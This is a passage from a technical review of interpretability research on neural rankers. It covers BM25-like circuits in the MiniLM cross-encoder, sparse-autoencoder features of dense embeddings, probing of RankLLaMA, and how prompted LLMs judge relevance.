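Lu and colleagues then repeated the test on 12 other datasets in fields such as finance, medicine and science, using BM25's top ten documents for each query. They fitted a new regression for each query length, so the test shows that the same kind of formula works on other datasets, but it doesn't show that a single set of weights would work across them.

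| Measure | Cross-encoder | Reconstruction | BM25 | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the cross-encoder's scores (median) | – | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Correlation with its ranking (median) | – | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Ranking quality (mean nDCG) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The ranking correlation of 0.76 is the more useful figure because the general level of a query's scores doesn't affect it. It varied widely, with a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.31.

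Lu and colleagues emphasise that the reconstruction reached 88.4% of the cross-encoder's nDCG. But with only ten documents per list, even random features reached about 69%. The reconstruction recovered a little under two thirds of the cross-encoder's advantage over random features, and it ranked documents worse than ordinary BM25.

BM25 also did slightly better than the cross-encoder itself on these short lists, which isn't typical of MiniLM. When Vast and colleagues had MiniLM rerank BM25's top 100 passages, it beat BM25 on nine of ten test sets, with an average nDCG of 0.53 against 0.41. On the TREC 2019 web queries, it scored 0.74 to BM25's 0.51.

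### Two uses of the circuit

In the trial with offensive words described in the first section, Lu and colleagues used the U₀ edit to make each offensive word count as more common. Stronger edits pushed more of the altered documents below the clean ones. They report the nDCG of 0.986 as a drop of 1.39%, which implies a starting value of 1. The figure therefore seems to measure how closely the edited model kept to its original ranking, rather than how good that ranking was.

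They also tried using the edit to prepare the model for a new field. Word rarity differs between collections, and the cross-encoder learned its rarity values from web pages. Before training the model further on NFCorpus, a collection about nutrition, they changed U₀ to match that collection's IDF values. They tried this both when training the whole model and when training only the embedding matrix.

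In both cases, the edited model ranked better results first than the unedited one did. Without the edit, training the embeddings alone worked about as well as training the whole model. Lu and colleagues infer that adapting to a new field may mostly require better embeddings. They call the result preliminary, and it comes from one collection and three random seeds. The embedding matrix contains about 11.7 million weights, more than a third of the model's total, so training it alone is still a substantial change.

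### How much of this is specific to BM25?

Most keyword formulas reward matches and give more weight to rare words. Lu and colleagues chose BM25 because it is well known, and they acknowledge that the model might equally resemble query likelihood or TF-IDF, a simpler formula that multiplies term frequency by IDF. Saturation and length normalisation would help distinguish BM25 from TF-IDF, but saturation follows from how attention works, and the reports on length conflict. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model multiplies rarity by soft matches better than it supports the claim that it computes BM25 in particular.

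BM25 scores each query word separately, but in the circuit, heads 8.10 and 9.11 let the rarest words change the signals of the others. For "Where is Wellesley", the match on "is" may add more to the score because "Wellesley" is in the same query. The regression has a separate term for each query token and none for such combinations, so this effect may account for some of the variance it misses.

Path patching could reveal only routes that carry word matches, because the researchers followed the effect of adding one matching word. If another part of the model checks whether a passage answers a "where" question with a place, adding "Wellesley" to the end would probably not reveal it. Lu and colleagues mention world knowledge as one possible source of the unexplained third of the variance.

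The researchers checked that MLP layers contribute little to the matching heads' input, but otherwise left them for future work. Vast and colleagues found some MLP neurons among the most important components in each of the three cross-encoders they studied, although attention heads were overrepresented among the highest-ranked ones.

If the model weighs term frequency, rarity and meaning together, this may explain why a similar cross-encoder did so badly on the axiom tests, which examine one rule at a time. Lu and colleagues suggest testing axioms in combination.

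### Other cross-encoders

No study has repeated the path patching on another cross-encoder. The closest to a replication is a 2026 study by Vast and colleagues, who used other methods to measure which parts of the input exchange information in each layer of the same MiniLM and two versions of monoBERT. In all three models, information flows in both directions between the query and document in the early and middle layers. After that, the important transfers go mostly to the query tokens, and in the last few layers to [CLS]. In MiniLM, the query tokens gather the signal in layers 8 and 9 and then pass it to [CLS], which agrees well with the circuit.

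This sequence also fits Lu and colleagues' explanation of why studies disagreed about whether BERT's document vectors depend on the query. Researchers could find evidence for either view, depending on which layers they examined.

The studies disagree about whether the same attention heads handle exact matches and matches by meaning. Lu and colleagues found that exact and similar words affect the score through largely the same heads. Vast and colleagues compared attention in relevant and unrelated passages and found separate groups of heads. In MiniLM, for example, heads 4.9 and 7.9 mostly linked identical tokens, while head 9.2 linked different ones. In every model they tested, the heads for exact matches came in earlier layers.

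The difference probably comes from the tests. A stray "Toronto" at the end of a document can match "Quebec" only through the general similarity of the two words, which the embeddings already encode. In an ordinary passage, later heads can also match words by their meaning in context. Head 9.2 isn't part of the circuit, which may therefore lack some of the matching that most distinguishes a cross-encoder from keyword search.

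An earlier workshop paper proposed how such heads find matches. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, studied the learned matrix A that a monoBERT head uses to compare two token vectors x and y. The strength of attention depends on

xᵀ A y

If A left every vector unchanged, this would be the dot product of x and y, and a token would attend most to tokens with similar vectors. The researchers found that the matrices of matching heads tend towards this behaviour. The heads also give more attention to pairs with one token in the query and the other in the document. These pairs can be distinguished because the vectors of all query tokens have something in common, as do those of all document tokens.

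The same paper gives a reason to doubt that every cross-encoder uses MiniLM's final step. When Vast and colleagues blocked information from the query tokens to monoBERT's [CLS], nDCG fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. When they blocked information from all tokens, nDCG fell to 0.48, the level of random ranking. The query tokens are therefore one of several possible sources of information for [CLS] in monoBERT, but the only source in the MiniLM circuit.

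The 2026 study also found that MiniLM moves information into [CLS] within one to three layers, and that most of the processing seems to be complete by then. The large monoBERT takes longer and keeps refining the information inside [CLS]. A weighted sum of word matches may therefore describe MiniLM's last step better than monoBERT's.

MiniLM may also detect signs that a document is not relevant. Vast and colleagues took a query and an unrelated document and blocked all attention except that of [CLS] to itself. As they gradually strengthened that attention, MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose, with a correlation of 0.92. They infer that the model treats a document as relevant by default, unless it detects evidence against relevance. BM25, in contrast, gives a document with no matching terms a score of zero.

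This was a single pair of texts in a very unnatural condition, and the result is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' ablation, in which losing the matching signals made the average document look non-relevant. But Vast and colleagues also found several MiniLM heads, including 3.8 and 9.9, in which query and document attend to each other more when the document isn't relevant. Neither head is in the circuit, and BM25 has no equivalent for them.

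### What running the circuit alone would show

Lu and colleagues rebuilt the score with a regression. A more direct test of whether the circuit is sufficient would be to replace the output of every head except the 19 and check whether the ranking holds. Researchers often use such faithfulness tests to find and compare circuits in language models.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show that these tests can rank the wrong circuit higher. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same model, checking which had the better faithfulness score and which more often gave the right answers on new prompts. The right answers were usually the full model's own. On four language-model tasks, using circuits found by four automatic search methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave fewer right answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on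 the method.

Those figures come from tests that replace missing signals with values from another prompt. The error rate for the four methods combined was 18.0% with this replacement, 27.6% with average values and 41.2% with zeros. Changing the measure of faithfulness did not solve the problem.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally receive input from those outside it, so replacing the outside signals also changes how the circuit behaves. A circuit can score well because the replacements happen to disrupt it little. To test this explanation, the researchers restored some of the original signals for 100 of the wrong preferences, and 96 of those preferences reversed.

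None of the circuits came from a ranker, so the error rates may not apply to MiniLM. But the problem could arise in any network whose components depend on one another, as they do in MiniLM, where heads 8.10 and 9.11 receive their signals from the matching heads. If the 19 heads alone reproduced MiniLM's rankings, they would be sufficient under that particular replacement, but another set of 19 heads might still describe the intact model better. Repeating the test with several kinds of replacement, and with queries not used to find the circuit, would make a good result more convincing.

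## What features are found inside dense embeddings?

A bi-encoder scores a document by comparing its embedding with the query's. It has no heads like those in MiniLM's BM25-like circuit, which match query words to document words. Each embedding is a vector of several hundred numbers or more that represents a whole text. Researchers have described embeddings mainly as lists of words from the model's vocabulary or as combinations of features that a second network learns.

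### Why a single coordinate rarely has one meaning

Park, Kim and Ko (2025) explain in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* why the simplest approach, studying one coordinate at a time, is unpromising. Rotating all the vectors changes their coordinates but not their scores. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), whose dot product is also 0.6. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect a model trained only on such scores to reserve a coordinate for one topic.

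An embedding may also represent more topics than it has coordinates, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis. Suppose a model has two coordinates and three topics. It can give the topics evenly spaced directions:

- birds: (1, 0)
- food: (−0.5, 0.87)
- boats: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first coordinate now depends on all three topics. A text about birds and food gets the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), which is closer to "birds" and "food" than to "boats". But a text about all three gets (0, 0), which loses the information about its topics. The scheme works only if each text involves few of the possible topics.

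Park and colleagues tested the 768 coordinates of SimLM, a bi-encoder. For each coordinate, they took the nine passages that activated it most strongly, added a random passage that did not activate it, and asked GPT-4.1 mini to identify the added passage. It succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 86% for the learned features described below and 10% expected from guessing. This suggests that the coordinates are somewhat coherent, but much less so than the learned features.

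### Reading an embedding as a list of words

The part of BERT that predicts hidden words can turn any vector of the right size into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, applied it to embeddings from DPR, a bi-encoder built on BERT. For an embedding e, the probability of token t is

P(t) = exp( vₜ · g(e) ) / Σₛ exp( vₛ · g(e) )

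Here vₜ is the token's row in the embedding matrix, g is a small learned transformation, and the sum runs over all tokens s. DPR's training never used this part of BERT, so the output might not have made sense.

The resulting word lists were easy to interpret. Ram and colleagues looked at the words that a question shares with the passage that answers it. Of these, 63% were among the question's top 20 tokens and 53% were among the passage's, compared with 16% and 8% for BERT before retrieval training. The passage lists also ranked the shared words far above the passage's other words, as if the embedding predicted what people would ask about the passage. The question lists sometimes added useful words. The list for "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?" included "justices" and the answer, "nine".

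The lists also suggest why some searches fail. For "Where was Michael Jack born?", DPR missed the right passage, and "michael" ranked low in that passage's list even though the word was in the title. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia. Among questions that BM25 answered well, DPR tended to fail when the words shared by the question and the passage ranked low.

To put the missing words back, the researchers built a vector for each token that makes BERT predict that token, weighted these vectors by IDF and added them to the embeddings. On questions about particular people, places and things, the share with an answer in the top 20 results rose from 49.7% to 65.4%. This is stronger evidence than the correlation that amnesia caused the failures, but it isn't proof. Extra keyword information might help a dense retriever even if it had not forgotten any words, just as the BM25 score helped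 cross-encoders.

*IMRNNs* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2026) also translates vectors into words, but its vectors describe changes made by a component added to the retriever. Both methods can only use tokens in the vocabulary, so they have to spread a concept such as "drug side effects in infants" over several tokens.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of features. It rewrites an embedding x as a much longer vector z, in which only a few entries are not zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

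z = TopK( W₁(x − b) + c )

x̂ = W₂z + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂.

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction is b plus the sum of k directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In the example with three topics, the dot products of (0.5, 0.87) with the three directions are about 0.5 for birds, 0.5 for food and −1 for boats. With k = 2, the TopK rule would keep birds and food, which are the right two topics.

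Other sparse autoencoders add a penalty on the total strength of the features, which encourages zeros but doesn't fix how many features remain active. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the top-k rule, which sets that number directly. Park and colleagues used a variant that applies the limit to a whole batch of texts, so a complicated text can have more than k active features and a simple one fewer.

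Nothing in this training requires the features to make sense to people. Researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model to label the feature.

### How much of the ranking survives?

If features explain a retriever's ranking, embeddings rebuilt from those features should preserve it. Park and colleagues trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on SimLM embeddings of MS MARCO passages and queries. They then replaced every embedding with its reconstruction, searched again and repeated the intruder test.

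| Average active features per text | nDCG, TREC 2019 | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.714 | – |
| 32 | 0.589 | 86% |
| 48 | 0.624 | 83% |
| 64 | 0.640 | 81% |
| 128 | 0.664 | 76% |

Autoencoders with more active features preserve more of the ranking, but each feature is harder to recognise. The autoencoder with the clearest features loses the most ranking quality, about 17% of the original nDCG.

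Part of the loss arises because ordinary training treats all reconstruction errors alike, although a small error can swap two documents with similar scores. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, added a second training objective to prevent this:

L = Σ P(q, d) · log[ P(q, d) / P̂(q, d) ]

For each query, P turns the original scores of a few documents into shares that add up to 1, and P̂ does the same with scores computed from the reconstructed embeddings. The objective is zero when the two sets of shares agree.

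For BGE, another bi-encoder, mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO was 0.361 with the original embeddings and 0.346 with embeddings reconstructed from 128 active features. Comparing the sparse features directly gave 0.331, or 0.276 without the added objective. On other collections, using the features alone lowered the score more, from 0.370 to 0.298.

### Can people use the features to predict a ranking?

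Park and colleagues gave six graduate students the labels and strengths of a passage's features and asked them to pick out the passage from ten. The students were right for 94% of 600 passages. The other nine passages were chosen at random, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to find the right one.

In a harder test, the students were given a query, two passages and the features of all three, and predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher. They were right about 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the kind of pair. The students could also read the passages, and the test had no comparison group without the features. But in one set of pairs, SimLM had ranked a non-relevant passage above a relevant one, so judging by relevance alone would have given the wrong answer. The students were right 92% of the time on these pairs, which suggests that the features helped.

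Features can also explain a particular retrieval failure. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about the immune system near the top and missed one explaining that viruses need a living host. The immune-system passage shared a feature about immunity with the query. The missed passage had a feature for viruses that depend on host cells, but the query's embedding did not activate it.

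### Steering results by editing features

Kang and colleagues edited features to change what a search returns. For the query "What is the primary focus of a university education?", they strengthened a feature labelled with words about employment and rebuilt the query's embedding. The top five results then included three about jobs, up from two. Strengthening a feature about learning raised the number of results about learning from three to five. In one example with another model, strengthening a feature labelled "energy, transformation, healing" had no such effect.

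In a larger test, they also strengthened each query's most activated feature in the relevant documents. At the highest setting, the mean reciprocal rank reached 1.0, the maximum. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, object that the test is circular, because the researchers used the known relevant documents both to make the edit and to measure its success. The test shows that editing features can change how documents rank, but not that someone could find the right feature without already knowing which documents are relevant.

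Kang and colleagues call the relationship between features and results correlational. This perhaps understates the effect of the edits, which did cause the results to change. It is still unclear whether the same features determine the ranking when nobody edits them.

### Latent Terms: BM25 over learned features

The autoencoders described so far learned from MS MARCO. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained theirs on general web text, with no queries or relevance labels. They also applied it to the vector of each token, before the retriever combines those vectors into one embedding. The method has four steps:

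1. Run a frozen retriever on web text and train an autoencoder on its final token vectors. It has 32,768 features, of which 16 are active for each token.
2. For each query or document, add up each feature's strength over all the tokens and take the square root.
3. Treat each feature as a word and its total strength as the term frequency. Calculate its IDF from the number of documents that activate it.
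4. Rank the documents with BM25, multiplying each feature's contribution by its strength in the query.

The table compares this with the retrievers' normal scoring. The BEIR columns show average nDCG over 15 datasets, and the LIMIT columns show recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 20.

| Model | BEIR, normal scoring | BEIR, features with BM25 | LIMIT, normal scoring | LIMIT, features with BM25 |
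|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (bi-encoder) | 0.415 | 0.474 | 0.027 | 0.510 |
| Nomic (bi-encoder) | 0.521 | 0.526 | – | – |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (late interaction) | 0.547 | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| BERT without retrieval training | – | 0.245 | – | – |

Ordinary BM25 over words scored 0.419 on BEIR. The features from Contriever, Nomic and the ColBERT model all scored higher, while those from untrained BERT scored much lower. An autoencoder therefore can't turn just any language model into a good search system, and the useful features seem to come from retrieval training.

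The improvement for Nomic is too small to mean much. Clavié and colleagues tuned BM25's settings for each dataset. On the 14 datasets for which they also report untuned results, the features averaged 0.536 with tuning and 0.527 without, while Nomic's normal scoring averaged 0.530. Contriever's improvement is much larger. Some of its biggest gains were on a collection about COVID-19 (0.448 to 0.709) and on Touché, the argument collection where neural models return too many short texts (0.153 to 0.357).

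### LIMIT, and what one vector cannot express

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIMIT, a test designed to expose a mathematical limit of embeddings. The number of coordinates in an embedding restricts which sets of documents can rank highest. In the extreme case, where each embedding is a single number, suppose three documents have the values 1, 2 and 3. A positive query ranks the third document first, and a negative query ranks the first document first. No query can rank the second document first, however well the model is trained. Adding coordinates allows more combinations but never removes the limit.

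The queries in LIMIT are simple, and BM25 finds 95% of the relevant documents in its top 20. Contriever finds less than 3%, but BM25 applied to Contriever's features finds 51%. The model's token vectors evidently contain much of the information needed for the task, even though its normal scoring uses almost none of it.

Clavié and colleagues conclude that the limits of single-vector retrievers lie in how they score documents, but their method does more than replace the dot product with BM25. It also uses the token vectors before the model combines them. When Park and colleagues applied a similar BM25 formula to features of SimLM's finished embeddings, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.411 to 0.368. The studies used different models, but the comparison suggests that much of Contriever's gain comes from bypassing the single vector. Results for ColBERT fit this explanation. ColBERT already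 compares token vectors, and replacing its normal scoring with BM25 over features made BEIR results worse.

The study also doesn't show that bi-encoders compute BM25, because the researchers supplied the formula themselves.

### Words, concepts and topics

BM25 suits these features because some are common and many are rare, roughly as with ordinary words. When Clavié and colleagues ranked documents by the dot product of Nomic's features instead, average nDCG on five datasets fell from 0.582 to 0.381. Removing the most common 1% of features had little effect on MS MARCO, but removing the most common 10% lowered nDCG by 8%, so many of the common features evidently help distinguish documents, unlike words such as "the" and "of".

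The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro sort all the features into three types:

- About a third are lexical and respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", whatever the context.
- About a tenth are narrow concepts, such as buying, which covers "bought" and "purchase".
- The rest are broad topics, such as ancient history, which covers "prehistoric times" and "archaeological park".

The researchers checked 500 of the classifications by hand and agreed with all of them. The proportions are based on the number of features of each type, so they don't show how much each type adds to a score. Shared words supply most of ColBERT's score, so the third of features that are lexical could easily account for more than a third of a score. Removing one type at a time and ranking the documents again would show how much each contributes.

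### Meaning that an autoencoder may miss

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, argue that an embedding can contain meaning that affects the score but is too implicit for an autoencoder to isolate. Examples are a document's central message or the questions it could answer. Their method tries to make such meaning easier to find:

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers for each of about 11,800 documents.
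2. For each of these three kinds of text, a small network learns to predict the text's embedding from the embedding of the original document.
3. An autoencoder trains on the embeddings of queries, documents and generated texts.
4. To explain a match, the researchers list the features that are active in the query and in either the document's own embedding or one of the three predicted ones.

In one example, the query is about Marx's account of profit and the passage is about surplus value. An ordinary autoencoder found only vague features in common, such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". *Xetrieval* found "Surplus value and capitalist profit", which was active in the query and in a predicted embedding but not in the passage's original embedding. This feature may capture a meaning hidden in the original embedding, or it may reflect what is typical of the topic, because the small networks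 also learn what summaries of similar documents usually contain.

Cai and colleagues therefore tested whether the features affect the retriever's own scores. They erased the shared features from the document's original embedding d:

d′ = d − Π(d − b)

Here Π keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen features' directions, and b is the autoencoder's constant. In a second test, the researchers kept this part and removed everything else. Erasing the features lowered the document's similarity to the query on all seven datasets, and keeping only those features raised it. Both effects were larger than with an ordinary autoencoder. Both were reversed for features that were active in the document but not shared with the query.

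The sign of these changes is partly a matter of arithmetic, because removing directions that are active in the query should usually lower the similarity. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is more informative, but it favours *Xetrieval*. To match the number of features, the researchers chose the most strongly shared ones from *Xetrieval*'s list but used every shared feature from the ordinary autoencoder.

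Cai and colleagues avoided the circularity of Kang and colleagues' experiment by choosing important features using 30% of each dataset's queries and editing those features for the other 70%. Weakening the features made rankings worse on most datasets, and strengthening them maintained or improved the results. The exception was a collection of tweets, possibly because its topics vary too much for one set of features to matter throughout.

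### Do the features belong to the retriever?

An autoencoder's features depend on how researchers train it. Park et al. and Clavié et al. both acknowledge earlier findings that such features are incomplete and vary with the training data. Clavié et al. trained each autoencoder five times and averaged the retrieval results. Averaging makes the scores more reliable but doesn't show that the five runs found the same features.

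Bouchacourt and Brison trained autoencoders on medical texts with an added objective that rewards correct rankings. With 64 active features, nDCG for a larger version of BGE rose from 0.531 to 0.571 on the training collection's test queries but fell from 0.382 to 0.319 on NFCorpus, the nutrition collection. The ranking objective accounted for most of the improvement. An autoencoder that ranks documents better than the original model has learned something new, so its features can't be purely a description of that model.

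The labels are another source of error, since language models wrote them in all these studies and some are plainly wrong. In Kang and colleagues' study, one of the most active features for the American football query "best wr in nfl history" is labelled "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", which seems to describe the labelling task. A passage about divorce lawyers' fees activated a feature labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", so that feature may respond to the word "court" in any sense.

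Bouchacourt and Brison tested feature labels by having a language model use them to predict whether a feature would be active in a new text. The predictions correlated with actual activity at 0.44 on the training collection and at 0.23 to 0.33 on five others. A list of each feature's typical words did almost as well as the written labels. Five medical experts did much better, and their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, but the features in that test came from the 60 with the best scores, out of 3,072.

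Even a correctly labelled feature may play no part in the ranking, just as a probe can read information that later layers ignore. This objection is weaker for finished embeddings, because no later layers remain. Leaving out the constant b, the reconstructed score is

q̂ · d̂ = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ(q) · zⱼ(d) · (wᵢ · wⱼ)

Here zᵢ(q) is the strength of feature i in the query, zⱼ(d) is the strength of feature j in the document, and wᵢ and wⱼ are the two features' directions. If every direction has length 1, a feature active in both texts adds the product of its two strengths to the score. The objection still applies to *Latent Terms*, because a feature of the token vectors can disappear when the retriever combines those vectors.

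Bouchacourt and Brison compared feature strengths in this way to diagnose a ranking mistake. The question was about laboratory monitoring for newborns taking retinoids, a group of drugs. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth because it strongly activated the features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance. The passage with the answer activated the infant health feature more strongly, but it never used the words "laboratory" or "monitoring" and ranked 23rd.

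However, the same score can be divided among features in many ways. A second autoencoder with different directions could reproduce the embeddings equally well but attribute the mistake to other features, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

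## Do large language models judge relevance in the same way?

The matching heads and the BM25-like circuit described so far come from small networks, such as MiniLM, which has 33 million weights. Most models in this section have 7 billion or more. In most of them, information can pass only forward through the text.

### Three ways to rank with a language model

Developers can fine-tune a language model to output a relevance score. In RankLLaMA, the last token can attend to the whole query and document, and a small learned layer turns that token's final vector into the score.

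Large language models can be prompted to rank documents without extra training. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) describes the usual pointwise method, in which the system asks the model whether each document is relevant and sorts the documents by how likely the model is to answer "Yes". Pairwise prompting compares documents two at a time, which can take 4,950 comparisons for 100 candidates. A listwise method such as RankGPT needs the model to write out the whole ranking in a usable format. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) tested RankGPT in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* and found that Llama 3.1 8B produced a correctly formatted list 99% of the time, while Mistral 7B did so only 34% of the time.

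A system can also ignore what the model writes and calculate scores from its attention weights.

### Which classical features can a probe recover?

Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2024), in *Probing Ranking LLMs*, probed four fine-tuned rerankers: two sizes of RankLLaMA, and versions of Llama 3.1 and Pythia that they trained themselves. They ran 500 MS MARCO queries with 100 BM25 candidates each, took the vectors after the MLP in every layer, and averaged them over all tokens. A linear probe then predicted one property at a time, from a list of 26. They measured its success by

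R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

In the 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA, the results were:

- **Recovered, with R² above 0.85 in some layer:** the number and the share of query words that occur in the passage, the average term frequency divided by passage length, and the variance of TF × IDF across query words.
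- **Partly recovered:** the similarity of query and passage according to BERT or T5, with R² up to about 0.7.
- **Not recovered:** passage length, the BM25 score, and the sum and maximum of term frequency, of TF × IDF and of length-normalised term frequency.

The recovered features became easier to read from the first layer to the last. The other three models gave similar results, with an R² of 0.95 to 0.98 for the two features that measure how many query words the passage covers.

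The missing BM25 score may not be a real difference from BERT cross-encoders, whose middle layers do contain BM25 information. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated IDF from each query's 100 candidates instead of the whole collection. Those candidates were retrieved with BM25, which favors documents that contain the query's rare words, so these words can be common among them. By the formula in the first section, a word found in 90 of the 100 candidates has an IDF of about −2.15, however rare it is in the whole collection. If they calculated BM25 in the same way, they were looking for a score quite unlike the one a search engine uses.

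The probes recovered the average of the length-normalised term frequencies but not their sum, which is hard to explain because the sum is the average multiplied by the number of query words. Averaging the vectors over tokens may account for some of the other failures, because it turns counts into proportions and so hides a passage's length. However, taking the maximum over tokens instead gave mostly similar results.

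The paper interprets a negative R² as a negative correlation between a feature and the neurons. But a probe can use a negative correlation as well as a positive one, by giving the neuron a negative weight, so a negative R² only means that the probe failed.

The researchers used integrated gradients on the last layer to check whether the ranking depends on the neurons they found. In 79 of 100 query-document pairs for the smaller RankLLaMA and 84 for the larger, these groups of neurons were within the 95th percentile for influence on the ranking. This is better evidence than the probes alone, but the researchers didn't switch the neurons off to see whether the ranking changed.

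### What fine-tuning changes in RankLLaMA

Perlman and colleagues compared RankLLaMA-7B with the Llama 2 model it came from. Its developers had used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

With r = 32, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 262,000 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The value of α sets the correction's strength. Because the correction is separate from W, researchers can remove it from chosen layers to restore their original attention.

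Fine-tuning Llama 2 raised its nDCG from 0.199 to 0.911 on 50 MS MARCO queries, each with one relevant passage and 99 random ones. A random order would score about 0.21, so the original model's scores were useless for ranking. But the original model had not been trained to output a score, so this result doesn't mean it had no information about relevance. The task is much easier than real reranking because most random passages have nothing to do with the query.

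The researchers then kept the fine-tuned attention in only six neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this within layers 10 to 18 raised nDCG by more than 0.4, over half of the full gain of 0.712. In a RankLLaMA trained on whole documents, the corresponding region was roughly layers 7 to 16, and keeping the fine-tuned attention there recovered over 70% of the gain.

However, all these versions kept the fine-tuned MLPs in every layer, while the model they were compared with had no fine-tuning. Some of the 0.4 may therefore come from the MLPs. Testing the fine-tuned MLPs with the original attention in every layer would show how much.

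To find out what the fine-tuned attention does, Perlman and colleagues measured the share of each head's attention that followed each of three patterns in 1,000 relevant query-passage pairs. The table shows how the change in each pattern's share correlates, across windows of six layers, with the effect on nDCG of keeping or omitting the fine-tuned attention in that window.

| Attention pattern | Change after fine-tuning | Correlation, kept | Correlation, omitted |
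|---|---|---|---|
| Between identical words | mostly falls, especially from layer 11 | 0.37 | −0.63 |
| To rare words | rises in layers 8–19, then falls | 0.92 | −0.89 |
| From document to query | rises in layers 8–22 | 0.71 | −0.68 |

The fall in attention between identical words may not contradict the idea that rerankers match words, because the measure also counts a token's attention to itself, which has nothing to do with matching. When the researchers counted only document words attending to the same word in the query, the correlations were 0.92 and −0.92.

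The "rare" category is also broad. Its threshold was roughly the IDF of the 180th most frequent word, so it includes nearly every word except ones such as "the" and "of". The second row may therefore show only that the model learned to attend to content words.

The high correlations come from 27 overlapping windows, and neighbouring windows share five of their six layers. Any two quantities that peak in the middle of the network would correlate strongly under these conditions. Perlman and colleagues list the correlational design, the single base model, the small candidate sets and the random negatives among the study's limits.

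The MiniLM circuit also relies mainly on matches between the query and the document, and on extra weight for rarer words. MiniLM collects the matches at its query tokens, but RankLLaMA must collect them at its document tokens because its query tokens can't attend to the document. The ablations don't show whether RankLLaMA then multiplies matches by rarity, as MiniLM appears to do.

### How a prompted model reaches "yes" or "no"

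In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that they did not train to rank. They took 100 MS MARCO queries, each with a relevant passage and a non-relevant one from BM25's top 100. They used a pointwise prompt to ask the model whether a document answers the query, and a pairwise prompt to ask whether the first of two documents is more relevant than the second.

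They used activation patching, as in the TAS-B experiments, but changed whole documents instead of single words. In one run the correct answer was "yes" and in the other "no". An effect of 1 means that a value copied from the "yes" run fully restored the model's preference for "yes", which is its raw score for that word minus its raw score for "no". The largest effects moved through the prompt as follows:

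1. In early layers, they were at the document and query tokens. With the pairwise prompt, patching the very first MLP at the document tokens had an effect of 0.64.
2. In middle layers, they were at the tokens of the instruction.
3. From layer 15 on, they were at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Attention in layer 15 had an effect of 0.35 with the pointwise prompt.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model first extracts information from the texts, then processes it according to the instruction, and finally puts the answer in the required form. As with TAS-B, the design guarantees that the effect moves from the changed text to the token that determines the output, so the only new information is where in the network this happens.

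Heads 15.4 and 31.1 stood out at the last token. The output of 31.1 directly favours the words "yes" or "no", while the output of 15.4 seems to need further processing by later layers. Heads 8.11, 10.1 and 10.2 had the largest effects at the query tokens, and patching only their attention from query to document gave similar results. But even the strongest of these heads had an effect of only about 0.1, so no single head in this model accounts for much of the relevance judgement.

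The researchers ranked the layers by their effects under the pointwise and pairwise prompts, then measured the overlap between the two rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). For attention, the overlap was above 0.5 everywhere except at the document tokens. For MLPs, it was high only at the last token, where it was close to 0.8. They infer that pointwise and pairwise judging share one mechanism. However, both prompts asked for "yes" or "no", which makes agreement in the later layers likely. In a pilot test where the model had to answer "document A" or "document B", the early layers behaved much as before, but the later layers behaved differently at the last token.

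The researchers then ablated the heads with the largest effects at each position by replacing their outputs with averages. They measured F1 for the model's yes/no judgements, where random answers score 0.5, and nDCG for its reranking of BM25's top 20 passages.

| Heads ablated | F1, pointwise | F1, pairwise | nDCG, pointwise | nDCG, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
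| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Top 20 at document tokens | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at query tokens | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 at instruction tokens | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
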